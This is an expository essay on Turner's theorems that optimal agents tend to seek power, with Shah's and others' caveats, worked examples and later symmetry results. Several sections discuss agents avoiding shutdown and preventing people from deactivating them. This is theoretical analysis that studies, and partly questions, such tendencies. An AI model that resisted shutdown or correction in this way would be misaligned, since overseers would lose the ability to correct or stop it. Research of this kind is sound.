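# Rohin Shah's caveats on Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems

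## What the theorems are about

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that pursue their goals optimally. Alex Turner began work on them in 2019, and the main paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), went through several versions over the next two years. The theorems use simplified environments, each consisting of a finite list of situations and the moves between them. In many of these environments, the best way to pursue most goals keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Researchers who worry about advanced AI had argued for years, without mathematics, that capable systems with almost any goal would tend to gain power and resist correction.

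Turner was a graduate student at Oregon State University when Daniel Filan interviewed him about the paper on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He later worked at Google DeepMind and wrote about his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley when the work began, and was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. In April 2018 Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research on AI alignment with added opinions, most of them his own. It had 2,443 subscribers at the time of the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*. Shah gave Turner feedback on the theorems in the summer of 2019 and then joined the project. He is the third author of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021).

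### Instrumental convergence

The informal argument goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He thought sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, prevent changes to their goals, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

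In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with many different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful. He listed five such steps: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. If a goal concerns the future, an agent that still exists then can usually do something for it, so the agent has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, yet filing them serves many human goals.

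Bostrom's thesis holds "for a wide range of final goals" and concerns only what many agents are likely to do. An argument in prose can leave open how wide that range is and what counts as a resource, and readers then fall back on intuition. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) complained that the arguments so far had been "purely philosophical", and observed that some people found them obvious and others preposterous. They counted Marvin Minsky among the believers, as he had speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might use up the Earth to build computers. They also cited a doubter, Mark Waser, who held that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics.

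Benson-Tilsen and Soares offered a first model. It divides a universe into regions, and the agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region. The agent has a stock of resources, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it assigns there. Extra resources can only widen its choice of actions, so they never hurt, and they help whenever the best available plan requires them. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will therefore generally still take the resources there if doing so yields more than it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares said the proofs were not difficult. A sceptic could fairly object that the model assumes much of what is in dispute, since it starts with a category of resources and makes them useful by construction.

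Turner wanted to do without that category. He was also responding to a public debate in 2019, in which some well-known AI researchers called talk of power-seeking machines anthropomorphic. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct. Turner and his co-authors replied that a tendency to seek power, if it exists, should follow from the layout of the environment alone, without any such instinct. Turner gave a further motive in his AXRP interview. Goodhart's law holds that optimising a stand-in for what one wants will give disappointing results. Turner did not think this explained why the results should be so bad "that you just die", and saw power-seeking as a large part of the missing explanation.

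### The waiting game

The theorems use Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a table that gives the chance of moving to each possible next state for each state and action. These chances depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. In the video game Pac-Man, the state would be the whole screen, and the agent sees all of it.

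Turner illustrates the theory with a five-state game. The agent begins at *start*, where it can take candy or wait. If it takes candy, it stays in the *candy* state forever. If it waits, it moves to the *wait* state, and from there it must go to *chocolate* or *hug*, where it stays forever.

In the theorems, a reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. At every time step, the agent receives the number for its current state as a reward. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the discount rate, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ at one half, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. Agents are farsighted when γ is near 1 and myopic when it is near 0. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

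Suppose candy is worth 0.6, waiting 0.1, chocolate 0.9 and a hug 0.3. After the first move, an agent that took the candy gets 0.6 at every step, while an agent that waited gets 0.1 once and then 0.9 at every step. With discount rate γ, the weighted average per step is 0.6 for candy and 0.1 × (1 − γ) + 0.9 × γ for waiting. Waiting is better when γ exceeds 0.625, so for this goal it is optimal for a farsighted agent to wait and for a myopic one to take the candy.

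All of this is textbook material. Turner and colleagues fix the environment, leave the reward function open, and ask what the best policies for all the different reward functions have in common. Normally one fixes a reward function and looks for the best policy for it.

### POWER

Determining whether optimal agents seek power requires a measure of power. Turner and colleagues start from an everyday sense of the word, the ability to achieve goals in general. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a deactivated agent has no power because it can no longer affect anything. On AXRP, Turner pointed to the French *pouvoir*, which means both "to be able to" and "power". The definition also removes the need to list resources beforehand, because anything that raises this general ability in a given environment counts as a resource.

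Turner's formal version of power, written POWER, is the best total reward an agent could collect from a given state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. The simplest distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Such rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID). The early theorems assume IID rewards, though not necessarily uniform ones, and the 2021 version drops the IID assumption.

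Raw totals need two corrections. They include the reward of the state where the agent already stands, which no choice can alter. They also grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Write V(s, γ) for the best total attainable from state s under reward function R, and E for the average over reward functions. Then:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

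The subtraction removes the current state's reward, and the fraction in front converts the rest to an average per time step. With uniform rewards, the result lies between 0 and 1.

In a state with no choices, such as *candy*, the agent gets that state's reward forever. The average of a uniform draw is 1/2, so the POWER of *candy* is 1/2. In a version of the game where candy, chocolate and a hug are all one step from *start*, an optimal agent goes to whichever has the highest reward, so the POWER of *start* is the average of the largest of three uniform draws. The chance that n draws all fall below x is x to the power n, so the largest draw averages n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 for three draws.

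In the waiting game proper, the state *wait* leads to two final states, so its POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate. The POWER of *start* depends on how farsighted the agent is. A myopic agent effectively chooses between the rewards of *candy* and *wait*, and averages 2/3. A farsighted agent cares almost entirely about its final state and can reach any of the three, so it averages 3/4. Between these extremes, the POWER of *start* is 2/3 + γ²/12.

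Turner and colleagues check that the measure behaves as a measure of power should. It is lowest exactly when the agent has no choice that makes any difference, and highest when the agent can jump to any state in one step and stay there. Delay reduces it. In their example, one state leads to three final states after a forced one-step wait, and another leads to two final states immediately. The first has POWER 1/2 + γ/4 and the second has POWER 2/3, so the first has more only when γ is above 2/3.

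An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, when the average POWER of the states it leads to is higher. Waiting therefore seeks POWER compared with taking candy, because it leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and taking candy leads to one with POWER 1/2. The term describes how two actions compare at one moment, not a lasting trait of the agent. An agent that waits and then takes the chocolate keeps its options open for one step, then gives them up by moving from a state with POWER 2/3 to one with POWER 1/2.

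### Optimality probability

POWER is a property of states and is not enough by itself to predict what an agent will do. For that, Turner and colleagues use a second quantity, optimality probability, which is the probability that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn at random from a given distribution D.

P(a is optimal at s, γ), with R drawn from D

One action has a higher optimality probability than another when it is optimal for a larger share of goals, with goals weighted according to D. The paper uses this comparison to represent instrumental convergence formally, and it is what "tend" means in the title.

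In the waiting game, a farsighted agent cares only about the final states. Candy, chocolate and a hug are equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent must wait to reach chocolate or the hug, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions. A myopic agent compares only the next two states, *candy* and *wait*, whose rewards come from the same distribution, so waiting is optimal for 1/2 of reward functions.

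For intermediate values of γ, we can use the weighted averages from earlier. Waiting beats candy when candy's reward is lower than (1 − γ) times the reward of *wait* plus γ times the better of the two later rewards. Because candy's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range equals that number. The chance that waiting is optimal is therefore the expected value of this weighted average, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 1/2, waiting is optimal for 7/12 of reward functions, and the share rises steadily to 2/3 as the agent becomes more farsighted.

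POWER and optimality probability do not always change together. Waiting leads to more POWER than candy at every discount rate, but its advantage in optimality probability disappears as γ shrinks towards zero. The theorems have to establish how the two measures are related, and Turner's first general claim about this was mistaken.

The 2/3 is the probability that an observer would assign to waiting if they knew the environment and knew that the agent acts optimally, but did not know its goal. Each agent in the theory has one reward function and pursues it without error, so the 2/3 does not mean that an agent waits two times out of three. A sufficiently farsighted agent takes the candy every time if candy carries the highest reward, and waits every time if a hug does. Turner and colleagues describe the distribution over reward functions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function",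 so an observer with other beliefs could arrive at another number. Someone certain that the agent values only candy would put the probability of waiting at zero.

In the argument about AI, the *candy* state can represent shutdown, a single state that the agent cannot leave. The agent can reach a larger set of futures only by continuing to run. On these assumptions, an observer who does not know the agent's goal should bet that a farsighted agent will avoid being switched off. That bet can be wrong because, as Turner told AXRP, anyone can write down a reward function that gives 1 for dying and 0 for everything else, and an optimal agent with that goal dies at once.

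## The 2019 theorems and Shah's first reservations

Turner announced the theory in a December 2019 post, and in its title he called power-seeking "provably" instrumentally convergent. He claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. In a paper that month, Turner and colleagues answered "yes" to the question of whether optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They concluded that the farsighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents in the real world would be "malign".

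Much of this confidence came from the last theorem in the paper, which Turner had misread. The theorem splits the POWER of the agent's starting state among the courses of action that produce it. Each course contributes its probability of being optimal times the average reward it brings when it is optimal. In the waiting game, a farsighted agent at *start* has POWER 3/4. Candy, chocolate and a hug are each optimal for a third of goals and bring 3/4 on average when they are, so each contributes 1/4. Waiting leads to two of them, so it contributes 1/2.

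With uniform rewards, the average reward of an optimal course lies between 1/2 and 1. The ratio of two contributions is therefore within a factor of two of the ratio of the two probabilities. Turner and colleagues reasoned that if one next state contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, an optimal policy is at least 50 times as likely to go through the first state as through the second.

The proof was sound, but each action's contribution already includes the probability that the action is optimal, which is what had to be predicted. A contribution also differs from the POWER of the state that the action leads to. Turner had thought the theorem supported the idea that agents head for states with high POWER, but it does not.

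Shah and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed this out. Turner amended the post and, before the end of the month, published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019). He admitted that the result was "a bit tautological", though he knew of no error in the proofs. The December paper had included an example in which agents do not converge on the state with the greatest POWER. Turner still saw a good chance of proving a general theorem that, from any given starting point, agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future.

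### The gap year

Shah also supplied the story that Turner used to explain the mistake. Shah told it himself in issue 78 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, on 26 December 2019. In the story, a student finishing high school can go directly to college or take a gap year. Most careers require college. A student who takes the gap year can use it to pursue one of the few careers that don't, or can go to college afterwards.

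A made-up example illustrates the problem. Suppose there are 100 careers, each equally likely to be the student's best, and 95 of them need college. Enrolling now rules out the other five, while a gap year keeps all 100 open. If career rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the student is farsighted, the gap-year state's POWER is the average of the largest of 100 draws, 100/101, or about 0.9901. For college it is the average of the largest of 95 draws, 95/96, or about 0.9896, so the gap year leads to the state with more POWER.

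Yet a student whose best career needs college gains nothing by taking a year out first. As long as a year out is worth less than a year in that career, the delay leaves the student slightly worse off. Going straight to college is therefore optimal for 95 goals out of 100.

The theorem about contributions still holds in this example. From the student's starting point, each career contributes 1/100 × 100/101, or 1/101. College accounts for 95 careers and the gap year for five, so the contributions favour college by 19 to 1, the same ratio as the probabilities. Nearly all of the gap-year state's POWER comes from careers that the student could reach sooner by another route. This cannot happen in the waiting game, because no final state can be reached both by waiting and by taking the candy.

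In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner concluded that one can't tell where optimal agents will go without knowing where they start. A researcher had objected that instrumental convergence shouldn't depend on the state of the world, presumably because a power-seeking agent should head for the powerful states from anywhere. Turner thought this was usually true but not always, since some powerful states are too far out of the way. High POWER would be the right thing to look for if someone were about to place an agent in the environment and hadn't yet drawn its goal, but an agent that already has a goal and a position can often go straight to what it wants.

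### Long games of Tic-Tac-Toe

A more secure result in the December paper needs no comparison of POWER between states. It applies in the limit where γ approaches 1, to final states that the agent can enter and then never leave. Shah summarised it for environments in which these are the only loops and every other action leads somewhere new. With IID rewards, every reachable final state is equally likely to be the best one, as in the waiting game. Write C for the set of all reachable final states and C₁ for some part of it. Then:

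P(the optimal path ends in C₁) = (number of states in C₁) / (number of states in C)

If one group of final states is more than K times as large as another, an optimal path is more than K times as likely to end in the larger group.

Shah gave the example of Tic-Tac-Toe against an opponent that plays perfectly by the normal rules. The agent isn't rewarded for getting three in a row. Instead, each board position has its own random reward, and after the game ends the agent keeps receiving the final board's reward forever. The number of reachable positions grows exponentially with the number of moves, so long games can end in far more positions than short ones. For most reward functions, the final board with the highest reward therefore comes at the end of a long game, and the agent plays until the board is full.

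Turner later drew part of the game tree with the numbers included. At one point in it, the agent has six possible moves. Five end the game immediately, and the other keeps five final boards within reach. That move is optimal for half of all goals, and each of the other five is optimal for a tenth.

A perfect opponent never loses, so the game can stop early only if the agent loses. The agent doesn't prefer a draw to a loss and is only heading for whichever board has the highest number, though someone watching might attribute the long games to skill or a wish to survive. After the correction, Turner still held that most agents prolong Tic-Tac-Toe and stay alive in Pac-Man, but only if they are farsighted enough.

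### Three complications

In a short opinion below the summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah wrote that he expected there would in practice be "a lot of complexity" in the reward distribution, the structure of the environment, and how powerful AI systems actually work. Such systems would not be perfectly optimal and would not know the structure of their environment ahead of time. He did not elaborate, but the waiting game is small enough to see what each point would change.

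The 2/3 for waiting depends on drawing every state's reward from the same distribution. Suppose the game's layout stays the same and candy's reward is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the rewards for chocolate and a hug range only from 0 to 1/2. The better of those two then averages 1/3, so waiting is optimal for a third of farsighted goals instead of two thirds. The POWER of *wait* drops to 1/3, below the 1/2 of *candy*.

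Turner and colleagues had acknowledged this in December 2019. They wrote that without identical distributions "we could not prove much of interest", because a distribution can be tailored to favour any part of an environment. The shape of a shared distribution matters too. In their small test environments, agents began to seek power at lower discount rates when high rewards were rare.

Nobody plans to give an AI system a random goal. Turner and colleagues replied that if random reward functions so readily lead to resisting shutdown, designers should have a specific reason to believe that theirs will not. This demand is fair, but it leaves open how often the reward functions people would actually write lead to resisting shutdown, and the uniform distribution is a poor guide to that.

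The structure of the environment matters just as much. If taking candy led to a choice among three flavours, each of them final, the game would have five final states, and waiting would be optimal for only 2/5 of farsighted goals. If the agent could instead step back from *candy* to *start*, taking candy would rule out no later options. Turner and colleagues later proved that when two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 that limit is about 0.01, whereas in the original game the POWER of *start* exceeds that of *candy* by nearly 1/4. The environments in Shah's summary don't let the agent go back in this way, though many real decisions do.

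Finally, Shah distinguishes an optimal agent from a learning system. In the waiting game, an optimal agent knows from the start that it can reach chocolate by choosing *wait*, but a learning system has to discover this. If it has only ever taken the candy, it may keep doing so even if its reward function values chocolate most. How often it waits depends on how it explores and learns, which the theorems don't address.

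Turner and colleagues took up part of this problem in an appendix to a later version. They observed that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. In their example, an agent faces a fork. The left branch has two final states that are easy to find. The right branch has three, but reaching two of them requires finding a particular action for each among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows everything has more POWER on the right, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that has not found the hidden actions can reach only one final state on the right, worth 1/2 on average, so it is better off on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore defined a second version of POWER, relative to the policies that an agent can actually come up with. This version measures ability better, but the theorems about what agents tend to do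 still assumed optimal policies, and Turner dropped that assumption only in later work.

Despite these reservations, Shah liked the formal definitions of power and instrumental convergence, and thought that results for particular kinds of reward distribution, environment and agent "can still provide useful intuition". The December paper had claimed much more for these results.

### Turner's rewrite

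A year later, the forum LessWrong reviewed its posts from 2019, and Turner rewrote his for the review. He changed "provably" in the title to "often". Since the first version, he had spent several hundred hours on the theory and learned that the general theorem he had hoped for was false.

His counterexample is another fork. One route leads to a glade, where the agent stays forever. The other leads to an oasis, then to a rock, and from there to a choice between mountains and a house. The oasis route leads to more POWER, and would on any sensible definition, because it leaves the agent one choice and the glade leaves none. Rewards are IID but cluster towards the top of the range, with a probability of x² that a state's reward falls below x. The agent is very short-sighted, with γ = 0.12. The glade's score is a single draw, while the oasis route's score is a weighted average of several draws.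 Averaging makes very high scores rarer, so the glade has the higher score more often than not.

Turner and colleagues say the glade is optimal for about 91 per cent of goals. That must be a slip, because the set-up they describe yields about 51 per cent. The counterexample still works at that figure, but only narrowly. A single draw beats a score of y with probability 1 − y². The other route's score averages at least 2/3, so its square averages at least 4/9, and the glade can't be optimal for more than 5/9 of goals at any discount rate.

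Turner replaced the general claim with two sufficient conditions. The first applies to farsighted agents. If two actions lead to separate sets of final states, the action with the larger set is optimal for more goals and also seeks POWER. The second applies at every discount rate. It requires that the part of the environment reached through one action contain a copy of everything reached through the other, plus something more. For example, a door to a room with three exits meets this condition when compared with a door to a room with two, if all the exits are alike and lead to different final states.

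These conditions deal with the gap year, where the two sets of careers overlap, and they partly answer Shah's point about the structure of environments. Turner also warned about applying them. For example, going to the airport seems to keep options open, but it doesn't for someone whose private jet can already fly anywhere. He still assumed that agents were optimal and fully informed and that rewards were IID, though he did not expect IID rewards in realistic tasks.

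Turner thought the case about shutdown was easier to make than most because it only requires showing that a small set of outcomes is rarely the best. He used a textbook grid of eleven squares, one of which stands for shutdown. A farsighted agent goes there only if that square has the highest reward, which is true for one goal in eleven, and adding more final states makes the share smaller. He argued that we don't need an accurate model of the real world to conclude this, since no reasonable model would have most goals favour deactivation. But he added that the model has to represent shutdown as a single final state. A model that also tracked how the agent had left the world before shutting down would have many such states, and the share of goals favouring shutdown would depend on how many.

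## The 2021 symmetry theorems and Shah's two caveats

For half a year Turner searched on and off for a way to do without IID rewards. Reward functions differ so widely that he couldn't see what he might prove about all of them. The solution was already in his own proofs, where he had compared two actions by relabelling the states so that everything reachable through one action matched part of what was reachable through the other. In 2021 he realised that he could relabel any goal the agent might have in the same way.

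Shah summarised the new results in issue 153 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, in the summer of 2021. He added no separate opinion this time, but ended the summary with two caveats. They concern the reward distribution and the structure of the environment, both of which he had raised as complications in 2019.

### The two shops

In a slightly shortened version of Shah's example, a local store sells books and video games, and a supermarket sells food, plants and tools. The agent can visit only one shop and cares only about what it brings home. Swapping the local store with the supermarket, books with food, and games with plants matches everything the agent could do at the local store to something it could do at the supermarket, with tools left over. This relabelling is an environmental symmetry.

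The swap turns any goal that favours the local store into one that favours the supermarket. For example, a goal in which books matter most becomes one in which food matters most. The swap never turns two different goals into the same goal, so each goal that favours the local store has its own partner that favours the supermarket. Some goals that favour the supermarket have no such partner. A goal in which tools matter most is one of these, because tools still matter most after the swap.

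The orbit of a goal contains all the versions of it that relabelling can produce. If a goal gives the five items five different values, its orbit has 120 versions, and in 72 of them the highest-valued item is in the supermarket. If the goal instead gives 1 to two items and 0 to the rest, its orbit has ten versions. The supermarket is strictly better in three, the local store is strictly better in one, and the shops tie in the other six.

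By Turner and colleagues' definition, most reward functions favour the supermarket if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour the supermarket as strictly favour the local store. Shah's summary used the simpler phrase "at least half", which is right if ties count for the supermarket.

Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a majority in each orbit is a stronger result than a majority overall. Turner illustrated the difference with Minesweeper. If half the tiles hide mines, a player might still be safe by clicking only on the left, because all the mines could be on the right. The new theorems correspond to a board where, for every tile, either that tile or its mirror image hides a mine, so a region and its mirror image can't both be safe.

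The argument works for beliefs about goals as well as for single goals. Relabelling a probability distribution over reward functions gives another distribution, and at least half of the distributions in each orbit make the supermarket at least as likely to be optimal as the local store. In an IID distribution, every state's reward has the same distribution, so relabelling changes nothing and the orbit has only one member. The IID distribution itself must therefore favour the action with more options, as the earlier theorem had shown.

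### Avoiding shutdown

For this result to hold at every discount rate, the futures available after one action must contain an exact copy of those available after the other. Turner and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to satisfy. They also prove a more widely applicable theorem for agents that maximise average reward per time step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, an agent following a fixed policy must eventually repeat a loop of states forever. Rewards collected before the loop don't affect the long-run average, so only the loops need to match.

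Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. Swapping it with any other state where the agent could stay turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. In the grid of eleven squares from Turner's rewrite, a goal with eleven different values has its highest value on the shutdown square in one eleventh of its relabelled versions. The 2019 argument needed IID rewards to derive that fraction. The new argument derives it by counting within each orbit, though the theorem itself guarantees only a majority against shutdown.

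This result concerns where agents end up, and they may pass through a state without staying there. A robot that maximises average reward tends not to idle forever in one particular spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot. It can't pass through shutdown, because it can't leave that state. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown altogether, and would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

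Shah's draft summary applied this to any sufficiently farsighted agent. At Turner's request, Shah restricted it to agents that maximise average reward. The paper's earlier claim that optimal farsighted agents usually acquire resources had also become only a conjecture.

### How likely is the relabelled goal?

Shah's first caveat is that we may know the relabelled goal is very unlikely. If we are confident that someone wants books and doesn't care much about food, it matters little that a food-loving version of that person would go to the supermarket.

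Suppose an observer thinks the agent wants exactly one item, with probability 0.9 for books and 0.025 for each of the other four. The supermarket then has a probability of 3 × 0.025 = 0.075 of being the right choice, and the local store has 0.925. Relabelling the items gives five versions of this belief, depending on which item gets the 0.9. In the three versions where that item is food, plants or tools, the supermarket's probability is 0.95. Most versions therefore favour the supermarket, as the theorem predicts. But the observer holds only the version that favours books, and so should expect the agent to go to the local store.

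The count treats every member of an orbit equally, whether or not anyone would build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. They also grant that designers usually try to write a good reward function, which is evidence about the goal that the theorems don't use. They reply that a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. That may be true, but it is a claim about how designers fail, which symmetry alone can't establish.

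Turner raised a related problem with reward functions built from a few measurable features. A designer might reward a delivery robot for parcels delivered and penalise it for energy used. Randomly shuffling the rewards among states would usually destroy their connection with parcels or energy. Most of the shuffled versions might favour seeking power, but a designer working with those two features could not write them down, even by mistake.

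### The simplicity prior

One could hope to avoid the problem by assuming that agents are more likely to have simple goals. A simplicity prior makes this assumption precise by halving a reward function's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. If all power-seeking goals were complicated, this prior would give them negligible weight.

Shah pointed out that this doesn't follow, and Turner gave a proof. Start with a program for a reward function that doesn't favour seeking power. Add code that finds an environmental symmetry and swaps the states accordingly before looking up their rewards. The longer program computes a reward function that does favour seeking power. Different originals give different results, so the weights add up, and:

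P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^−(K + c) × P(not power-seeking)

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the relabelling, and c is a constant for the code that applies it. If K + c were 15 bits, power-seeking goals would have at least 1/32,768 of the weight of the others.

Turner agreed that the bound looked weak, but he thought it was also very loose. It counts only one relabelling, although a large environment has an enormous number of them, and it leaves out every power-seeking goal that someone could write directly. He guessed that the true share might be significant, but he did not prove it.

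Turner later had to weaken the bound further. He had originally claimed that the number of extra bits did not depend on the environment, since a short program could try every relabelling until it found one that worked. But the program needs a description of the environment to test the relabellings, and that description counts towards its length. Otherwise any text would count as simple, since a trivial program can output whatever it receives as input. The guaranteed share therefore shrinks as the environment becomes more complex. Shah's summary needs the same correction, because it relied on the same kind of search when it described the power-seeking version of a goal as only slightly more complex than the original.

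The simplicity argument shows that favouring simple goals does not reduce the probability of power-seeking to zero, so the theorems can't be dismissed just by assuming such a preference. Shah's caveat still stands, because the guarantee may be tiny in a complex world, which allows beliefs far more lopsided than the 0.9 for books.

### Does the world have the symmetries?

Shah's second caveat is that all this relies on symmetries in the environment. He said it was "still a matter of debate" whether good models of the environment would have them. Turner thought most environments people consider do have them, though randomly generated ones usually don't. Turner and colleagues argue that the structured environments common in reinforcement learning have repeated parts. For instance, if a robot can move among three similar rooms, the places where it could settle divide into three matching sets.

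The most persistent critic on this point was a commenter named Ofer, who had spent more than 40 hours reading and discussing successive versions of the paper. Shah had posted a draft of his summary under Turner's announcement of the results. The draft excluded actions that leave the agent where it is, and Ofer replied that it should exclude longer cycles too. Shah thought the particular case Ofer had in mind didn't work as a counterexample, but he then found one that did:

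Z ↔ S → A → B

The agent starts at S and can also stay put in any of the four states. From A it can reach only A and B, while from Z it can reach all four states because it can return to S. Replacing A with Z and B with S turns the futures available from A into some of those available from Z, so Z seems to offer strictly more futures.

Yet a farsighted agent goes to Z only if Z has the highest reward, and goes to A if either A or B does. With four different reward values, the agent should go to A in half of the relabelled versions, go to Z in a quarter, and stay at S in the rest. As with the gap year, the agent could reach most of the extra options at Z sooner without going there. Shah changed his summary to require that the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and Ofer then saw no further counterexamples. The mistake was only in the summary, since the theorem's conditions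 already exclude such cases.

Ofer also asked about a one-way street, where the agent can stop at any point or drive on, and where the last state stands for shutdown. On a street with five states, a farsighted agent at the start should drive on for four fifths of the goals that assign each state a different value, even though staying at the start preserves the most options. Turner replied that most of these agents still end up somewhere other than the last state, as the theorem predicts. Both were right, but the example shows how easily one could misread "optimal policies tend to seek power", since most of these agents immediately give up some power.

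### Ghosts that move at random

Ofer's most damaging example was a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost moves at random. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man to illustrate the shutdown result. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays forever on a screen showing the final positions. If the ghosts move predictably, a player who avoids immediate death can steer towards many final screens, and the relabelling can swap any of them with the immediate-death screen.

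With a random ghost, each plan for staying alive gives a mixture of possible final screens, whereas immediate death gives one screen for certain. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into a mixture, so the theorem does not apply.

Randomness can even reverse the result. Suppose immediate death leads to one known screen. A player who survives can go up or down, and each direction leads with equal chances to one of three further screens. That makes seven screens, and the player's goal gives 1 to five of them and 0 to two. There are 21 versions of this goal:

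| Where the two zeros fall | Versions | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| One on the death screen, one elsewhere | 6 | Survive |
| Both among the screens for the same direction | 6 | Tie |
| One among the screens for each direction | 9 | Die at once |

In the last row, death guarantees a reward of 1 per step, while survival gives 2/3 on average. Death is better in nine versions and survival in six, even though survival leaves more choices and possible futures. Survival may well be better in a real game, which offers far more than two plans, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

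Ofer asked for an example of an environment with randomness at every step to which the main claim applied. Turner's reply addressed another of Ofer's objections, about whether optimal agents would avoid breaking a vase, but not this one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the conference paper that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to satisfy, and they leave environments that are only "almost similar" to future work. This supports Shah's caveat, because a detailed model of the real world would contain a lot of irregular randomness.

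Ofer complained more broadly that the paper gave no simple description of the environments it covered and no reason to care about those environments in particular. Ofer also thought nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Adam Shimi, another commenter, answered that the condition was easy to put into words: one action must lead to more long-run behaviours than another. He thought this captured many of the real situations that worry people.

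Turner strongly disagreed with nearly all of Ofer's criticism. He compared the theory to a hammer he had already found useful, and named Tic-Tac-Toe, Pac-Man and two other test environments where he thought it gave the right answers. He conceded that the paper should explain its conditions better. He also pointed to the "Note of caution" in his announcement, where he had written that the results assume optimal policies and a finite environment that the agent can see completely. He had warned there too that not all environments have the right symmetries, and that even if most goals favour power in one situation, it does not follow that most goals favour it in most situations.

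The same announcement said the theory was "beginning to explain why alignment is so hard by default". This claim is much stronger than the note of caution allows. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. An explanation of why misaligned AI would be catastrophic would need to cover that.

### Coherent about what?

The choice of what goals are about came up again later in 2021, under issue 167 of the *Alignment Newsletter*. Some arguments for AI risk start from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), which define coherent preferences among gambles. An agent that satisfies them behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Shah had long held that this alone does not make an agent pursue goals in any ordinary sense. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises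 a utility function that rewards twitching.

In issue 167, Shah wrote that coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as that there is a resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. A commenter replied that coherence is sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over. Shah answered that this was itself "an assumption", and not an obviously true one. The commenter thought any coherence argument already specifies what the preferences are about. Shah suspected they only disagreed about the word "assumption". But he was looking for arguments which conclude that there is a real chance of someone building a catastrophic agent, and those have to explain why a real system would have coherent preferences over states of the world.

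In a post on coherent preferences, Turner showed that relabelling the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences relabels the matching utility function in the same way, so the orbit theorems also apply to coherent preferences. Where the theorems' conditions are met, most coherent preferences over states favour staying alive and keeping options open. But if the preferences are over complete histories of actions and observations, coherence "tells you nothing about what behavior to expect". Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought this was a plausible way to formalise the distinction between goal-directed AI systems and others.

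A small example shows why the tendency disappears. An agent makes three choices in a row, each between two actions, and one of the two first actions shuts it down. Suppose the history keeps recording its choices after shutdown, even though they no longer have any effect. There are then eight possible histories, and four of them begin with shutdown, so a goal that values one history above all the others favours shutdown in exactly half of its relabelled versions. If the goal concerned only the final state of the world, the four histories that begin with shutdown would count as one outcome, and the agent could reach up to four others by staying on.

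Ofer had made a similar point shortly before the new version of the paper appeared. Adding a log of the agent's actions to the description of an environment enlarges the set of states, and most goals over those states give the agent no reason to avoid shutdown. Ofer found it absurd that such a small addition could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner accepted the mathematics, but replied that nothing in the real world resembles a log that keeps recording a destroyed agent's choices. Even a security camera would stop recording them. He also expected instrumental convergence to appear in practice, because he thought people would want to give AI systems structured goals rather than random preferences over histories. That expectation depends on which goals people are likely to choose. In his first caveat, Shah says that a count of relabelled goals leaves out this kind of information.

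## Retargetable decision-makers and what carries over to trained systems

One of Shah's caveats in 2019 was that real AI systems would not be perfectly optimal. In late 2021, Turner came to think that his theorems had never really depended on optimality. They depend instead on the agent's choices following its goal. If swapping the values of two outcomes also swaps the agent's chances of choosing them, the counting argument still works.

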